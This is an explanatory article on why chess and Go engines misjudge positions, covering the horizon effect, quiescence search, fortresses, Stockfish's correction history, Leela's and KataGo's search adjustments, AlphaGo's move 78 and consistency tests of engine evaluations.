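In an example from Marsland's *Computer Chess and Search* (1991), a white bishop on a1 pins Black's queen on g7 to the king on h8, so the queen cannot leave the diagonal. Black will lose the queen for the bishop, a net loss of 6 points on the traditional values. Each of four black pawns can delay this by moving onto the diagonal and blocking the bishop until the bishop takes it. In the full position, given in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Horizon Effect*, Black starts 4 points ahead on material. The table shows the material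 count that a simple engine would reach at each search depth.

| Search depth in plies | Pawns Black gives up | Material count for Black |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | +3 |
| 4 | 2 | +2 |
| 6 | 3 | +1 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Queen for bishop at once | 0 | −2 |

At all these depths, giving up pawns scores better than −2, so the engine starts sacrificing them. Once the four pawns are gone, the bishop still attacks the queen, and Black ends up at −6.

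Delaying moves can also change the game value. Friedel's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (2020) shows a position from the early 1980s that Black wins easily by giving up a rook. Current engines find mate in 14 moves. To delay losing the rook, many programs of the time instead put four pawns, one after another, in front of the attacking bishop and reached a draw. Friedel also shows how to save a lost game against a popular chess computer of 1983 by declining to capture a trapped knight. The threatened capture stays within the computer's horizon, so the computer keeps postponing it by giving away the pawns it needs for the win.

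Quiescence search, the usual repair, continues with captures after the nominal depth. According to Netlib's *Quiescence Searching*, the side to move can either accept the evaluation of the position or try to improve on it with a tactical move. In symbols, the value of a position $s$ becomes

$$q(s) = \max\Big(f(s),\ \max_{m}\,\big[-q(s_m)\big]\Big)$$

where $f$ is the evaluation from the point of view of the side to move, $m$ runs over the captures and perhaps some checks and promotions, and $s_m$ is the position after $m$. The minus sign switches to the opponent's point of view. If White has just lost a queen and can take one back, $f$ is −9, the recapture leads to 0, and $q$ is 0. If White's only capture is queen takes protected pawn, that line leads to −8, and White accepts the original evaluation instead.

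Accepting $f$ assumes that some quiet move is at least as good as doing nothing. This is false in zugzwang, where, as Plaat explains, every possible move makes the position worse. It is also false when the opponent has a threat that the side to move cannot meet. In Marsland's example, each line ends with Black to move and the queen under attack, so accepting the material count means treating the queen as safe.

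Berliner's example, which Friedel reproduces, shows that quiescence search misses quiet threats too. Black's pawns are about to trap a white bishop on a4. A three-ply search finds that 1.Bb3 fails to 1...c4, which attacks the bishop again. The engine plays 1.e5 instead, because 1...dxe5 2.Bb3 uses up the three plies. Black can still trap the bishop with c4, but that move isn't a capture, so the quiescence search ignores it. White has lost a pawn for nothing, and on the next turn the engine gives up a rook for a bishop for the same reason.

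Programmers have responded by searching some lines further. Richard Greenblatt's 1960s program Mac Hack extended each new best line by two plies to check that its advantage lasted. This exposes threats that take one move to carry out, but not those that take two. The Chessprogramming wiki quotes the programmer Robert Hyatt, who considers the horizon effect impossible to eliminate. Amir Ban, another programmer, replied that limiting the damage should still come first, because horizon effects restrict a program's strength more than its search depth does.

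Similar errors have affected top human play. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) describes the eighth game of the 2004 world championship match, in which Vladimir Kramnik followed a line that his engine had scored as winning for him during preparation. Deeper analysis showed that Peter Leko's mating attack was faster than Kramnik's passed pawn, and Leko won.

A modern engine's horizon is uneven because it searches moves that look bad less deeply. It can therefore mishandle a sacrifice that forces stalemate. A losing player may be able to offer the last piece that can move, and if the opponent takes it, the game is drawn. Stockfish's search often pruned such sacrifices or took too long to find them, according to the developers' notes in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20250418-1232* (2025). The change described there keeps the move when a draw would be an improvement, the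 piece is the player's last mobile one apart from pawns, and moving it does not free a square for the king.

The same notes describe an error caused by quiescence search, which does not detect stalemate. Its result could overwrite a correct draw score that the normal search had already stored. The engine now stores mates and stalemates as if it had searched them more deeply, so that they are not replaced.

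### Fortresses

In a fortress, a side with much less material holds a draw because the opponent cannot break in. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose composed two extreme examples to explore the difference between human and computer thinking. In one, White has only a king on a1 and five pawns. Black has a knight, three bishops and five pawns, and is 12 points ahead. Every pawn is blocked. The knight and two of the bishops are shut in behind their own pawns, and the third bishop can move only on light squares, while White's pawns all stand on dark squares. White draws by moving the king back and forth.

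Search does little to correct an evaluation that scores such a position as a win for Black. A repetition counts as a draw, but Black can avoid repeating for a long time by moving the free bishop to different squares. Each of these lines ends with the same blocked pawns and the same wrong score. The fifty-move rule would eventually make the game a draw, but only after 100 plies.

Small changes affect how hard the position is. Zahavy and colleagues found that a web version of Stockfish handled it better when they gave Black an extra pawn on a7. They suggest that this is because the pawn takes away the black king's last free square, which lets the search identify stalemate as a likely result. If White instead has a knight on b6 and Black's king is on a7, White wins despite being 9 points behind. The knight can keep the position closed while White's king helps it oppose the free bishop and capture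 Black's pawns. A rule that scored every blocked position as a draw would therefore also misjudge some positions.

Zahavy and colleagues assembled 53 positions from Penrose's two compositions, known fortresses and variations on both. They counted a position as solved if the engine's evaluation after a search was close to the correct result, so the test measures the evaluation, unlike the tablebase experiments, which measured the choice of move. The table gives results from a shorter and a longer search for Stockfish, for Crystal (a Stockfish derivative with code to detect fortresses) and for a retrained AlphaZero about as strong as the original. The shorter search was two minutes, or a million simulations for AlphaZero, and the longer one was 20 minutes, or 100 million simulations.

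| Engine | Solved with the shorter search | Solved with the longer search |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 30% | 32% |
| Stockfish 15 | 42% | 57% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 54% | 58% |
| AlphaZero | 41% | 45% |

Searching a hundred times as much raised the share of test positions AlphaZero solved by only about four percentage points. Changing the training data had a far larger effect. After a smaller training run, which produced a weaker player, AlphaZero solved 3.6% of the positions with a million simulations. It solved 96% when the researchers started half of the self-play games from the test positions and a second set of difficult puzzles, without supplying any answers. AlphaZero had played the positions out many times, and the results of those games had corrected its value network.

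The group had started every position with the fifty-move counter at zero. When they added copies with the counter already at 20, 40, 60 or 80 plies, games reached the draw sooner, and AlphaZero solved the last few of the 53 positions.

This repair worked much better on variations of the training positions than on new positions. When the group trained AlphaZero on 36 randomly chosen positions and tested it on the other 17, it solved 88% of them. When they left one Penrose position and all its variations out of training, it solved only 12% of those. KataGo's developers saw the same pattern when they trained it against particular attacks.

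Zahavy and colleagues mainly proposed training a team of ten players with different styles. The players share one network, which receives a label identifying the player it should play as. All ten earn a reward for winning, and nine earn another for placing their pieces differently from the rest of the team. The table compares the team with ordinary AlphaZero on three sets of puzzles, using 100 million simulations.

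| | Penrose and fortress positions | 15 long puzzles | 200 positions from a chess forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 45% | 30% | 66% |
| The team's ordinary player | 50% | 42% | 68% |
| The team, with a rule to pick one player's answer | 50% | 42% | 78% |
| At least one team member correct | 55% | 53% | 84% |

The team often contained a player with the right answer, but the engine had to identify that player from the players' own search results. Those results are unreliable in fortresses, and the selection rule did no better there than the ordinary player. The team also beat AlphaZero by about 50 Elo in fast games from unbalanced openings, when the player for each opening was chosen by its results in other games.

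In real games, the misjudgement can lead an engine to lose. An engine that scores a drawn position as winning will avoid repetition and try to open the position, even with bad moves. Zahavy and colleagues cite a 2008 game in which grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura closed the position against Rybka, then the strongest engine, and offered it sacrifices. Rybka pressed too hard for a win and lost.

### Correcting the evaluation during the search

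Stockfish can correct part of an evaluation error during a search, using a method called Correction History. According to Stockfish's release notes, this and other refinements let version 18 detect stalemates and evaluate fortresses significantly better, though the notes include no figures.

The method relies on the fact that a search often returns a different score from the direct evaluation of the same position. Stockfish records the difference in tables indexed by features of the position, such as the arrangement of the pawns. When it later evaluates another position with the same pawns, it applies the stored correction. If $f$ is the network's evaluation, $v$ the value returned by the search and $c$ the stored correction, a simplified version of the update is

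$$c \leftarrow c + \alpha\,\big[v - (f + c)\big]$$

where $\alpha$ sets how quickly the correction changes. Stockfish gives deeper searches more weight and limits the size of the correction.

If $\alpha$ is one quarter and the network scores a blocked position at +300 centipawns, but a search finds a draw, the correction changes from 0 to −75. If the same thing happens twice more, it changes to −131 and then −173. The engine then scores a new position with the same pawns and a network score of +280 at +107.

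In a fortress the pawns rarely move, so thousands of positions in the search share one correction entry, and what the engine learns in one line applies to all the others. The search must first find lower scores somewhere, for example in lines that end in repetition. If every line returns the same inflated score, the engine has no difference to record. The correction also applies to any other position with those pawns, including some that the network had judged correctly.

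### Won positions that the engine does not finish

An engine can correctly evaluate a position as winning and still fail to win, as the chess transformers of Ruoss and colleagues sometimes did. The transformers predict winning percentages in 128 equal bins, so the top bin covers everything above 99.2%, or about +1,300 centipawns on the Lichess curve. The training data also scored every forced mate as 100%, whatever its length.

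In one game against a human rated 2145, the smallest model could have forced mate in three moves with a knight check, but it chose a different knight check that forced mate in five. Either move wins, but the network has no record of its earlier moves, so it may not continue the mating sequence on its next turn.

The delay matters because each extra move is another chance to go wrong. A player with a 1% chance of spoiling the win on each move will do so about 3% of the time over three moves and almost 40% over 50. The network's scores may be accurate for every position, yet they are no higher for moves that win sooner.

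As a workaround, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the model's best moves, but only when both programs rated all of the model's top five above 99%. To reduce accidental draws, they also set the winning percentage to 50% for any move that would cause a threefold repetition. The model still could not detect a repetition several moves ahead.

An AlphaZero-style engine has only an expected score between 0 and 1, and in a completely won position almost every sensible move scores close to 1, so the score barely distinguishes them. Stockfish largely avoids this problem because its centipawn scores keep rising after the expected score has flattened out, and it ranks shorter forced mates above longer ones.

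Leela's developers therefore added an output that predicts how many more plies the game will last. When Leela is clearly winning, its search gives a small bonus to moves that should end the game sooner, and when it is losing, to moves that should prolong it. Suppose two moves both have an expected score of 0.99, but the network predicts 20 more plies after one and 60 after the other. The bonus makes Leela choose the first. It has to stay small, or Leela might choose a quick attack over a slow ending that wins more often.

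### Winning by half a point

Another habit of engines that maximise winning chances puzzled Go players. When AlphaGo was ahead, it often played slack moves, which give up points for no visible reason. It won the first game of its 2017 match against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by only half a point.

AlphaGo's training counted every win as 1, whether by half a point or by fifty. Suppose it can choose between a simple move that wins by about 2 points in 99% of games and a sharper one that wins by about 20 points in 96%. The simple move is correct because it loses one game in a hundred instead of four. Choosing it is not evidence that AlphaGo's evaluation was wrong, even if a person who judges by the margin thinks it threw away 18 points.

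This defence depends on the two estimates being accurate enough to compare. If the network gives 99.2% for one move and 99.0% for another, the difference may be noise. In that case, giving up 18 points for the higher estimate makes the win no safer and leaves less room for a later mistake in counting. An engine that is far behind, as White is at the start of a handicap game, has a similar problem. Every move gets nearly the same low estimate, so the engine may play pointless moves when it should be waiting for its opponent to make a mistake.

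KataGo's search therefore also takes the predicted margin into account. In simplified form, it maximises

$$W + c\,g(m - m_0)$$

where $W$ is the predicted result from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, $m$ is the predicted final margin, and $m_0$ is the margin predicted for the current position. The function $g$ is steepest around zero and levels off in both directions, so a few extra points matter when the engine can realistically gain them, but an enormous margin earns little more than a large one. The constant $c$ sets the weight of the margin.

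Suppose the margin term favours a 20-point win over a safer, smaller one by 0.05. If the safer win has a 99.2% chance and the larger one 99.0%, their values of $W$ are 0.984 and 0.980. The difference is less than 0.05, so KataGo chooses the larger win. If the chances are 99% and 96%, the values are 0.98 and 0.92, a difference of more than 0.05, and it chooses the safer win. A larger weight on the margin term would make KataGo play more like a human who wants to win convincingly, but it would also lose some games that an engine maximising only its winning chances would win. David Wu added the term mainly to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and playing with a handicap, and it does so even if it doesn't improve KataGo's score in even games.

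### Move 78

AlphaGo misjudged who was winning in the fourth game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) recounts that AlphaGo had not anticipated Lee's 78th move, which commentators called brilliant, and that it then made an error and lost its only game of the five. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo had given move 78 a probability of about one in 10,000. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote during the game that the mistake came at move 79. AlphaGo's value network still put its chances of winning at about 70% then, and the estimate fell sharply only around move 87.

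MCTS can take a long time to try a move with such a low probability. Suppose it selects moves using the formula $Q + cP\sqrt{N}/(1+n)$ with $c = 1$. If all the opponent's replies in a position have the same average value, the search visits them in proportion to their probabilities, so it first tries a move with $P = 0.0001$ after about 10,000 visits to that position. If the move starts with a value 0.05 below the others, the search doesn't try it until $0.0001\sqrt{N}$ exceeds 0.05, which takes 250,000 visits. If the value network then also wrongly rates the move 0.05 below the others, the second visit comes after about a million. The position is one of many in the tree and gets only a share of the visits, so a search can easily end before it has examined the move properly.

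More visits help, but only slowly, so another option is to make the search explore moves to which the policy network gives low probability. Zahavy and colleagues describe a study by the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson in which Leela failed to solve some fortress positions even after a million simulations, in many cases because it had hardly explored the right move. Its results improved when Steingrimsson had it consider several of its best moves instead of one and guided it through the stages of the solution. Wider exploration can weaken ordinary play because it leaves fewer visits for the moves that are usually best.

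The policy network can also learn from more varied games. Zahavy and colleagues raised the share of their long puzzles that AlphaZero solved from 76% to 88% by starting some training games partway through the solutions. The share reached 94% when AlphaZero also chose its first 15 moves in each game at random, favoring moves with more visits. AlphaZero had trained on these puzzles, so the results show that too little exploration had been part of the difficulty, but not how well it would find surprising moves elsewhere.

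### Why famous failures do not give an error rate

People notice and publish an engine's failures much more often than the positions it judges correctly, so a collection of failures cannot show how common they are. Some collections, such as Penrose's, contain only positions composed to defeat engines. Others are filtered from larger sets. For one of their tests, Zahavy and colleagues took the 20,000 hardest of about three million Lichess puzzles and selected 560 that Stockfish 15 could not solve with a search of 10,000 positions. Stockfish would therefore score zero on this set with that search, but it solved 99.9% with 20 minutes per move. Neither score estimates how often Stockfish goes wrong in a game.

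Consistency tests avoid this kind of selection and do not require knowing the game value. If a position has no castling rights, its left-right mirror image has the same value. If the two sides swap colours and the board is turned accordingly, an evaluation of +25 for White should become −25. When an engine gives two equivalent positions different numbers, at least one of the numbers is wrong.

Hu and colleagues summarise several such tests. Méndez and colleagues checked Stockfish on more than 40,000 positions and found noticeable inconsistencies of every type they looked for. Martin and colleagues reproduced these inconsistencies at the original search depth of 10 plies, but found Stockfish much more consistent with deeper searches and on positions from real games. For each position they tested, the differences disappeared beyond some depth. Fluri and colleagues found that both Leela and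 Stockfish failed all four of their checks. One check was that the evaluation should change little after the engine plays its own recommended move.

These tests can miss errors that affect both positions equally. The mirror image of Penrose's fortress is also a fortress, and an engine that scores both versions as a win for Black passes the test.
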